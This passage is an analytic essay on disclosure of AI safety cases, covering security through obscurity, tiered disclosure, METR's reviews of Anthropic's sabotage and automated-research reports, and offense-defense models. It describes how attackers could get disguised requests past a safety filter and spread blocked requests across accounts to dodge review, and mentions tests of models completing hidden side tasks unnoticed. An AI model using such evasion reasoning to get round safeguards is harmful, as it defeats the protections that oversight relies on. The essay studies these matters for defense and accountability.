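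Organizations then became more reluctant to publish such data, and Cynthia Dwork and other researchers developed differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics computed from personal records. It guarantees that if two datasets differ in only one person's record, the probability of any result differs between them by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where *ε* is a number the designer chooses. With *ε* = 0.1, adding one person to the data raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows the method and the value of *ε*, because only the random noise has to stay secret.

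The anonymization case shows that a working attack can change minds when general doubts have failed to, but it is weaker evidence for publishing the flaws of an AI safeguard. As Hall and colleagues note, nobody could undo the release of the old datasets, so anyone who learned the technique could try it on existing copies. The people in those datasets lost their privacy, which is serious but not comparable to a pandemic. Open research on the methods also led organizations to publish less of the data. An AI company could similarly describe its filter but withhold the requests that defeat it.

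The nearest precedent Hall and colleagues offer for the misuse of AI is the long dispute over encrypted messaging and other privacy tools, which protect both dissidents and criminals. They call this parallel limited, and they say that computer security has no equivalent to the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

Hall and colleagues also admit that publishing a metric can make it easier to game, which matters more directly for safety cases. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it, and developers build AI systems by optimizing metrics. Hall and colleagues still see important benefits in publishing metrics, because a description of a system is seriously incomplete without them. But they know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know exactly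 how it works.

Fraud detection is arguably such an analogue, and practitioners there favor secrecy for this reason. Schneier's example of airline screening rules may be another. Hall and colleagues draw their examples mainly from cryptography, software and data privacy, so their case for openness is weakest for the part of a safeguard that most resembles a fraud detector.

In the invented example, both the attacker and the company could game a metric. An attacker who knew how the filter scored requests could reword one until its score fell below the cutoff. The company could train the filter on requests like those in its test until the miss rate fell from 3% to 1%, even though requests disguised in unfamiliar ways would get through as often as before. Secrecy hinders the attacker, but it also helps a company that wants a flattering number, because outsiders can't see how the company arrived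 at it.

### Mistakes that outsiders find

Another argument for publishing a safety case is that its writers may reason badly, and outside readers may notice what the writers missed. This argument would hold even if secrecy made every safeguard stronger.

Kerckhoffs told a story about official overconfidence. During the Russo-Turkish war, a French military attaché sent the War Ministry an enciphered dispatch. The official who could decode it was away, so the minister asked a staff officer to try without the key. The officer, fortunately the minister's own son, read it within hours. Kerckhoffs went on to publish a new way to break widely used ciphers of a type that a French general had called unreadable. He did not think that exposing the army's weakness made him a bad citizen, because foreign enemies could one day exploit that weakness.

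Schneier wrote in 2002 that outsiders had found flaws in every cryptographic system he could think of that was developed in secret and later disclosed, including two NSA designs. Banks may have made similar mistakes. Ted Lemon, another contributor to the 2009 issue of RISKS Forum, wrote that experts who knew how banks protected cash card PINs would have mocked the method, and that obscurity had helped only the attackers. He was relying partly on press reports.

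The more people read a safety case, the more likely someone is to notice a mistake. If each careful reader has a 10% chance of noticing that the invented company has no evidence for its assumption of independence, three internal reviewers would have a 27% chance of catching the mistake, and thirty outside readers would have a 96% chance. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it favors publication. The real advantage would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Publication would also let more criminals look for gaps, but this mistake is in the company's statistics. A statistician could question it without knowing which disguise worked, and a criminal would gain little from the correction.

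The case for publishing assumes that capable people will read the document. Bellovin thought that publishing source code probably improves security, but only if enough competent defenders are motivated to examine it, and he noted that serious bugs had survived for a long time in open software. Schneier set two conditions. A large group of people must be able and willing to evaluate the system, and others on the same side must be building similar systems and able to learn from its mistakes. He would not publish the algorithms that guide missiles, because few people other than potential enemies could use them.

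AI safety cases meet Schneier's second condition fairly well, since several companies use similar combinations of refusal training, filters and account checks. They only partly meet the first. METR and independent critics such as Mowshowitz already review what companies publish, but few people can judge both a statistical filter and a plan for a biological weapon. Hall and colleagues report that many AI companies' terms of service also forbid or discourage the tests that critics would need to run. If a company bans these tests, readers have to trust the miss rate it publishes.

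### A filter that always leaks

Opponents of publication can accept the history and still argue that it is irrelevant. A published cipher stays secure because someone who knows the method but not the key still faces an impossible amount of work. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy is possible with a long enough key, meaning that an enemy who intercepts a message learns nothing new about its contents. Nobody has proved anything similar about a statistical filter, which always lets some dangerous requests through. If the filter fails even when attackers know nothing about it, a principle about what remains secure after disclosure may not apply.

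The lack of a proof does not settle the matter, because Kerckhoffs asked only for practical security, and most ciphers in everyday use have no complete proof either. People trust these ciphers because skilled attackers have tried publicly for years to break them and failed. AI filters have a much worse record, including the universal jailbreaks that government testers found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

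Hall and colleagues' warning about false security suggests the reply that a filter's leaks are a reason to distrust it rather than hide it. A safety case that relies on a 3% miss rate may contain an unstated premise that no capable attacker will learn how the filter works while the model is on sale. Shannon advised assuming the opposite. If the case fails without that premise, the company needs safeguards that do not depend on the filter, such as stricter account checks, or it should not offer the dangerous capability.

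I cannot rebut this reply as a criticism of the safety case, but it leaves open what a company should do with a weak filter already in use.

Describing it in detail would not make it any stronger. Spafford, who helped popularize the slogan against security through obscurity, later wrote in a CERIAS post that obscurity "actually works in many cases", because it costs attackers effort and their probing can give them away. He added that owners should not use it as their primary protection or expect to keep a flaw secret indefinitely. By this reasoning, the invented company would withhold the 30 successful requests while it repairs the filter, and recalculate the remaining risk as if attackers already knew the design.

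## The case for publishing the argument and withholding details

Supporters of tiered disclosure think a company can give the public, vetted reviewers and government different amounts of detail about a safety case. They would publish the argument, because any careful reader can test it and a criminal gains little from it, and give the dangerous details only to people who can check them and have agreed to keep them secret. A company already practices tiered disclosure if it publishes its filter's design but not the requests that defeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the company's practice in this way. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

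When details are withheld, readers must take a reviewer's word for them. The reviewer therefore has to see the right material, be free to disagree in public, and tell readers how much the withheld material mattered. Reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025 offer some evidence on each of these points.

### Anthropic's rules for redaction

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. In it the company promises to keep redactions to a minimum and lists four grounds for making them:

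- legal duties, such as export controls or contracts with other firms
- intellectual property, including training methods and trade secrets
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

The list is open-ended, since the reasons "include but are not limited to" those named. Only the public safety reason is mainly about criminals and terrorists. The intellectual property reason mostly protects the company from competitors.

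Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". The same revision reduced the number of employees who see the full report. The LessWrong post's author had objected that all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic now promises the full report to at least 200 of those employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

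Outside review is mandatory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

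The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of the company's directors) can each decide alone that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review when the two conditions are not met, and it must approve the reviewers.

The definition of "significantly redacted" sensibly depends on whether readers can still assess the argument, so one missing number could matter more than ten missing pages about training. But the condition about automated research leaves a large gap. If a model could help novices make a biological weapon but could not automate AI research, Anthropic could redact its report heavily, and the policy would not require an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

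When a review does take place, the reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Besides assessing the report's evidence and reasoning, they answer four questions about the redactions:

- What is their general nature and scope?
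- Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gives in public?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Are any of them material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The question of whether the withheld details matter to a dispute probably helps outsiders most. If the answer is no, they can give the public text nearly as much weight as a complete one. If it is yes, they know the public text leaves out something relevant.

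### What METR's early reviews found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answered these four questions before the current policy existed. It covers the report by Bowman and colleagues on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic had removed the status of some internal research and technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ across generations. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction in place, so readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact. It also agreed with the two stated reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information.

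METR judged only two of the redacted items to be material. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute is the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR used the estimate to judge whether Opus 4 might be dramatically more capable than its predecessor. The other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which affected whether the report's conclusions also applied to the newer model.

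METR asked Anthropic to summarize this information publicly. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate with METR. It also gave some details of the difference between the two models. Readers could see what kind of evidence the conclusion depended on and that a reviewer had examined it, but they couldn't check the estimate. METR couldn't verify it directly either.

Private access also helped METR expose a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Someone with only the public text could hardly have discovered this. METR also wanted to interview employees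 who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions, and the hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic had labeled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labeled the fifth as public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These are small complaints, but most readers see only the labels, so they could not have found these problems themselves.

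The March review also shows that a promise to mark every redaction has limits, because the marks don't cover what a company never wrote down. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. One was about a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. In another answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments. The public learned of both problems from METR's review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts in the report.

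In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was the most critical of the three reviews, although there were no specific redactions to assess. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, based partly on a small staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A report with no redactions thus had weaker public support for its conclusion than one with five, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how well readers can judge a safety case.

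Anthropic revised both 2026 reports after METR criticized them, so METR published two versions of each review. METR recommends the version based on the report as METR first received it, which shows readers what Anthropic had written before outsiders objected.

### When the hidden evidence is the important part

Until the summer of 2026, METR could reasonably tell readers that they were missing little. That changed with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard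 to describe without revealing what they hid.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. At 1.3, AI research would be only modestly faster, while 3 would be well past the doubling in Anthropic's policy. An expert who suspected that METR had misread the evidence could not redo the analysis. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

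METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of the same work and draws on both the private and public versions of the August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to Brinsa, the public report put the speedup from AI at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

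The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was. Publishing "roughly two" seems unlikely to have helped a criminal, or to have helped a competitor much. A company's uncertainty about its own conclusion is part of the argument, so tiered disclosure should make it public. The private review worked here, because METR noticed the difference and reported it. Readers found out on November 5, almost four months after the date the assessment covered.

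The dispute reached the British Parliament on November 27, when Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the redacted material could help other developers go faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it privately to a committee that has to judge the risk.

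His argument is a fair test of tiered disclosure, which is supposed to include government. A parliamentary committee might leak more easily than METR, and Anthropic could reasonably ask for a supervised reading instead of sending a copy. But the company refused because of what competitors might learn, and its policy has no procedure for showing a private report to legislators.

### Redaction rules in law

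Three sets of public rules also let developers withhold details. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers that redact information must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

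New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow the California law closely.

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models have applied since August 2025. Companies that sign the Code give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

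The American and European rules therefore favor different readers. California requires developers to publish a document with the redactions marked and keep the full version in case an investigator needs it later. The EU's Code gives a regulator the full document from the start but guarantees the public much less. Anthropic's policy sometimes requires an independent reviewer to tell the public whether the missing parts mattered, but neither set of rules does.

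### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewers who see only a finished report depend on the company to include the right information. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it was giving six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's to reduce this problem. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. The company cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

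These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked from the internal August report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, though it removed nothing and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the two reviews published in November, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This limits the harm from redaction because the public can at least learn that evidence is missing.

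METR had used a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report says at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company that wants to withhold something important therefore has to accept a public note saying so.

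OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of this is settled practice. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a second group of evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. There is also no established way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could greatly increase the number of trained evaluators, but it would also give Accenture a large business interest in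 staying on good terms with Anthropic.

### The invented case in three tiers

The table applies tiered disclosure to the invented company's safety case.

| Part | Public version | Reviewers also see | Outsiders rarely or never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A lone novice who needs dozens of good answers over several weeks | The ranked list of attacks that worry the company's biologists | Specific routes to a weapon, except for government specialists |
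| Capability results | Novices plan far better with the bare model than with a search engine | The test questions and how graders scored the plans | The most dangerous answers |
| Safeguards | The three safeguards, their general design and the rule for reviewing accounts | How the company trained the filter, and records of whether staff follow the rule | The filter's weights and each account's threshold |
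| Test results | 30 successes in 1,000 requests, grouped by unnamed disguise | The 30 requests | The answers to them, except for reviewers who know biology |
| Known weaknesses | How many there are, how serious they are and when the company expects to fix them | Which kind of conversation is weak, and how long account reviews take | Working examples of faults the company has not fixed |
| Remaining risk | The whole argument, including the assumption of independence | The same calculation with the confidential figures | Nothing |

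Government specialists appear in the top row because some details help the people who would have to detect an attack. Anthropic's policy has a similar provision for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon. Anthropic would identify the most worrying routes and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection.

The test results are the hardest part to divide into what to publish and what to withhold, because readers need them to find the mistake in the company's argument. The company could replace them with a note saying that, for public safety, it has removed the 30 requests. Although the note would be accurate and the reason good, readers couldn't tell whether the 30 successful requests had little in common or all used the same disguise, so the report would arguably count as significantly redacted under Anthropic's definition.

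Grouping the results avoids this. Suppose the testers tried 20 disguises in 50 requests each, and the company publishes the number of successes for each disguise, identifying the disguises only by letter. If the successes were scattered, most letters would have one or two, but if they all used the same disguise, the company would report 30 successes out of 50 for disguise F and none for the other 19. Readers could then see that the miss rate was 60% for one disguise, although the average was 3%. Someone using F would need about 67 requests to get 40 useful answers, rather than the 1,300 they would need at the average rate. Even if staff reviewed every account after its tenth blocked request, about three accounts would be enough.

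The public would learn all this without learning what F was. Criminals would still learn from the grouped results that at least one disguise works very well, which is an idea hazard. An attacker who could think of the same 20 disguises and tried each three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer with F. The search would trigger about 58 blocked requests, so the attacker would need seven accounts if they abandoned each one after nine blocks. The letters therefore offer little protection if the disguises are easy to guess, and in that case the company should repair the filter before it publishes the results. It should repair such a filter even if it publishes nothing, because an attacker could run the same search without having read anything.

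Reviewers with access to the requests would still have to check whether the company had hidden the problem by splitting F into ten slightly different disguises with three successes each, and whether its testers had missed whole families of disguises.

### Too few reviewers

Relying on reviewers is risky if there are few of them and they are close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is not really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

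Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy excludes relatives, partners and housemates but not friends, and in a small field most experts know one another. METR hasn't seemed timid so far. It found the February report's evidence inadequate and publicly contradicted the impression given by the August report. But it agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to sell.

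Tiered disclosure also lets outside readers do some of the reviewing. In the invented case, they could notice from the public argument alone that the assumption of independence was unsupported. Reviewers would have the narrower task of checking whether the 30 requests shared a disguise, which one competent person could do in an afternoon.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside auditors are valuable, but that people are asking them to verify claims before anyone has settled how to measure the risks. Adding more reviewers would not fix this. An accountant can check a company's books privately because the rules of accounting are public and well established. Researchers have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a company's training may simply have taught the model to do well on the tests. Reviewers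 then have to use their own judgment, and if the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't dispute that judgment or develop better standards from it.

This objection is strong for misaligned models and for METR's estimate of the speed of research, which one expert might reasonably have put at 1.3 and another at 3. It is much weaker for the invented filter. It is fairly clear whether a disguised request got a useful answer, so two reviewers with the same 1,000 requests should get similar counts.

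### Company control over the reviews

Every arrangement described here lets the company remove something from the reviewer's text. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review in October 2025 or from the one by Jurkovic and colleagues a year later, but it redacted heavily in November 2026. A critic could conclude that Anthropic started redacting as soon as the findings became important. Anthropic could reply that it had more to redact because the November work drew on far more confidential material, including training metrics and scores for unreleased models. The public record fits both explanations.

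Narrowing what a company can remove would help. The November terms covered any nonpublic information, which could include almost everything a reviewer learns inside a company. A company could instead agree in advance to a list of protected subjects, such as model architecture and the text of working attacks, and leave everything else to the reviewer. It could also agree never to alter the reviewer's answer to the question about materiality. In the invented case, the reviewer could then still write that the 30 requests undermine the company's argument, even if the company removed the explanation.

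Delay can be as damaging as redaction, because a safety case is most useful before many people rely on the model. The 30 days in Anthropic's policy are a request to reviewers and do not limit how long the company may take to make redactions. A company has good reason to delay publishing the details of a fault while it repairs it, but it can usually say at once that a serious fault exists.

### Leaks from the private version

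Even a private report can leak. Outside reviewers are an obvious target for a rival state, since they may hold secrets from several companies and have much smaller security budgets than those companies. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

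A reviewer may still add only a little to the total risk, because many employees already have the same document. Suppose each of 200 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the private report or having it stolen. The chance of at least one leak or theft is about 18% a year. Six equally careful reviewers would raise it to 19%, and six who are each ten times as likely to leak or lose the report would raise it to 23%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company worried about leaks should first look at how many of its own staff need the full text, as Anthropic did in July.

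The private report doesn't have to include the most dangerous details. The invented company could keep the 30 requests on a single computer in its office and let reviewers examine them there. Anyone who stole the report would learn which kind of conversation was weak, but would still have to find a disguise that worked.

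## How much a description of the safeguards helps an attacker

Tiered disclosure makes sense only if a company can tell which details help attackers more than defenders. Three models published between 2002 and 2020 are meant to predict this. None is about safety cases, and they don't all lead to the same advice about the invented company's filter.

### How many tries an attacker gets

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Either the computer security maxim that there is no security through obscurity or the Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships can therefore be right, depending on the case. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by teaching them to fix the weakness or by alerting more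 of them to it.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publication improves security for open source software but damages it in military settings. It makes little difference when the information is already public. Information sharing is harder, because defenders need to inform one another without attackers finding out.

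How much attackers gain from a description of the safeguards depends largely on whether they could learn the same thing by attacking. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire wrote that secrecy is less useful when there are many attacks, when attackers learn from each one, and when they talk to each other. His earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. A hidden camera stays secret much longer, because a trespasser can pass it many times without noticing.

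The invented company has both kinds of defense. Its filter resembles the pit, since a user finds out immediately when it blocks a request and can try another. Its rule for reviewing accounts is more like the camera, because the user sees nothing until staff close the account. By this reasoning, attackers would learn little from the filter's general design that they couldn't easily find out themselves, but they might learn a lot from a description of the monitoring. Swire thought that security alone probably did not justify openness about surveillance systems, though other reasons might.

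A defender can also make every attack resemble a first attack. In Swire's example, the owner fills in some of the pits between attacks and digs new ones in unpredictable places, so even a perfect map of the old pits no longer shows a safe route. Setting a separate random review threshold for each account has much the same effect.

The effect on defenders gives less reason to publish. Swire thought disclosure helped defenders most when a system had many users, its maker could not reach only the friendly ones, and nobody could order users to install a fix. An AI company that runs its own filter can change it for everyone at once without telling anybody. Publishing would therefore help defenders only if outsiders found faults the company had missed, or if other developers realized they had the same faults.

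Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised Swire's paper but thought it underestimated how hard it is to know what an attacker learns from each attack. A defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will assume they need weeks to work something out when they need much less time. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate. An AI company can count the blocked requests on an account, but it can't see what the user has concluded from them or whom the user has told.

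### When secrecy slows both sides equally

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that secrecy can hinder attackers and defenders by exactly the same amount. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used a standard model of how software becomes more reliable. A large system begins with many flaws, testers try inputs at random, and the owner removes every flaw they find without adding new ones. The testers find the obvious flaws early and the others more and more slowly. After a long period of testing, *t*, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is roughly

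*K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original system. If each test takes an hour, *K* is 1 and testers have spent 10,000 hours, an attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find something they missed.

Now suppose the owner hides the design, which makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If this hindered only attackers, their chance of success on each test would fall to *K*/(*λt*), and with *λ* = 10 they would need 100,000 hours. But if the testers also had to work without the design, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/*λ*. They left more flaws behind, and the two effects cancel:

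(1/*λ*) × *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*.

The attacker is back to 10,000 hours.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that the equivalence theorem had dismayed people because they read it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The equivalence holds only under the model's assumptions, and he was more interested in what makes it fail.

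For a safety case, the most important exception is that the company's own testers can see everything. Anderson thought this mattered little for commercial software, because a few dozen insiders might test a product for a year before tens of thousands of outsiders tried it without the source code. An AI company could be in the opposite position if its staff and invited reviewers do most of the serious testing. His reasoning extends to a mixture of the two. If insiders test for *s* hours and honest outsiders for *u* hours, secrecy multiplies the time an attacker needs by

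(*λs* + *u*)/(*s* + *u*).

With no insiders, the result is 1, as in the theorem. With 5,000 hours from each group and *λ* = 10, it is 5.5. Publication could still be better if it attracted more honest testers, but they would have to put in 50,000 hours instead of 5,000 to make up the difference. If a description only doubled the speed of everyone who read it, 10,000 hours would be enough. The case for publishing a filter's general design is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing details that would make attackers ten times faster.

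Another exception favors openness, because Anderson's team had often seen vendors keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. A further exception favors secrecy. Attackers can concentrate on one neglected spot while defenders have to cover everything, and a published list of weaknesses would show attackers where to concentrate.

Attackers also benefit when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. In Anderson's extreme example, there are a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000, which leaves a 99.9% chance that the defender missed the attacker's flaw. An AI filter may have this problem because people can word a dangerous request in many ways. Outsiders who each reported one wording that got past the filter would hardly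 reduce the number that work, but they could help a great deal by noticing that thousands of wordings disguise the request in the same way.

### Why AI may favor attackers more than software does

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Researchers who objected borrowed many of their arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments depend on facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically.

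According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need enough people working on a solution, and the solution must work and be affordable to put in place. Attackers gain most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

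Different parts of a safety case are most useful to attackers at different skill levels. A novice would gain a lot from seeing one of the 30 successful requests, because using it takes almost no skill. An account of how the company trained its filter would mean little to most novices, while a rival state may employ people who could work out the method without it. That account would be most useful to someone in between, such as a small criminal group with one good programmer.

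Shevlane and Dafoe gave three main reasons to expect publication to be riskier in AI than in software:

- AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can issue a patch that stops people from recognizing one another by voice.
- Attackers can train against a detector. Researchers built a model called Grover to generate fake news and study how to detect it. After a detector had removed some of Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of the new ones.
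- The defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which are the most likely to make a discovery by themselves. Publication then tells them little.

One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It does not weigh benefits such as scientific progress or public accountability, so this isn't a recommendation to stop publishing. The paper also rejects the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, and argues that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

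The argument about social habits applies only weakly to the invented company, which can change its filter as easily as a website can change its code. It does apply to the damage if the filter fails, since some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. The Grover result is another reason to keep the filter's weights secret. The argument about well-informed defenders is weaker here, because METR's reviews found problems in Anthropic's reports that the company had not noticed or had not disclosed. A company is probably better at finding jailbreaks than at finding mistakes in its own reasoning.

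### A race to find the flaw

Much of the disagreement comes down to which side publication speeds up more. Suppose the invented filter has one serious flaw that nobody has found. Attackers need *a* days on average to find it and defenders need *d* days. Suppose also that a side's chance of finding it on any given day doesn't depend on how long it has already looked, so the waiting times are exponential. The chance that attackers find the flaw first is then

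*d*/(*a* + *d*).

Suppose that before publication the attackers' average, *a*, is 100 days and the defenders' average, *d*, is 90 days, which gives attackers a 47% chance of winning. Publication then cuts *a* to 60. If it also cuts *d* to 40, the attackers' chance falls to 40% and publication has helped the defenders. If it cuts *d* only to 80, the attackers' chance rises to 57%.

The number of outsiders who read the document carefully could account for the difference between 40 and 80 days. Suppose the company's staff would take 90 days alone and each honest outside reader would take 720. Independent searchers' rates add up, so with *n* readers

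1/*d* = 1/90 + *n*/720.

Ten readers bring the average down to 40 days, while a single reader brings it down only to 80.

| Arrangement | Attackers' average | Defenders' average | Chance attackers are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 100 days | 90 days | 47% |
| Published, ten outside readers | 60 days | 40 days | 40% |
| Published, one outside reader | 60 days | 80 days | 57% |
| Unpublished, four vetted reviewers | 100 days | 60 days | 38% |

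Publication helps only if it speeds up defenders by a larger factor than attackers. Here the defenders' average has to fall below 54 days, which takes six readers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, found a loosely similar pattern in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, where growing investment by both sides favored attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high. A safety case that almost nobody checks may be worse for security than none, even if the same document would be useful if many people read it.

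The last row of the table supports tiered disclosure. Four vetted reviewers who are no faster than the outside readers do slightly better than ten public ones, because attackers don't get to read the document. This assumes that the four work independently and that none of them leaks it. The comparison also leaves out everything else the public might want from a safety case, such as evidence that the company is keeping its promises.

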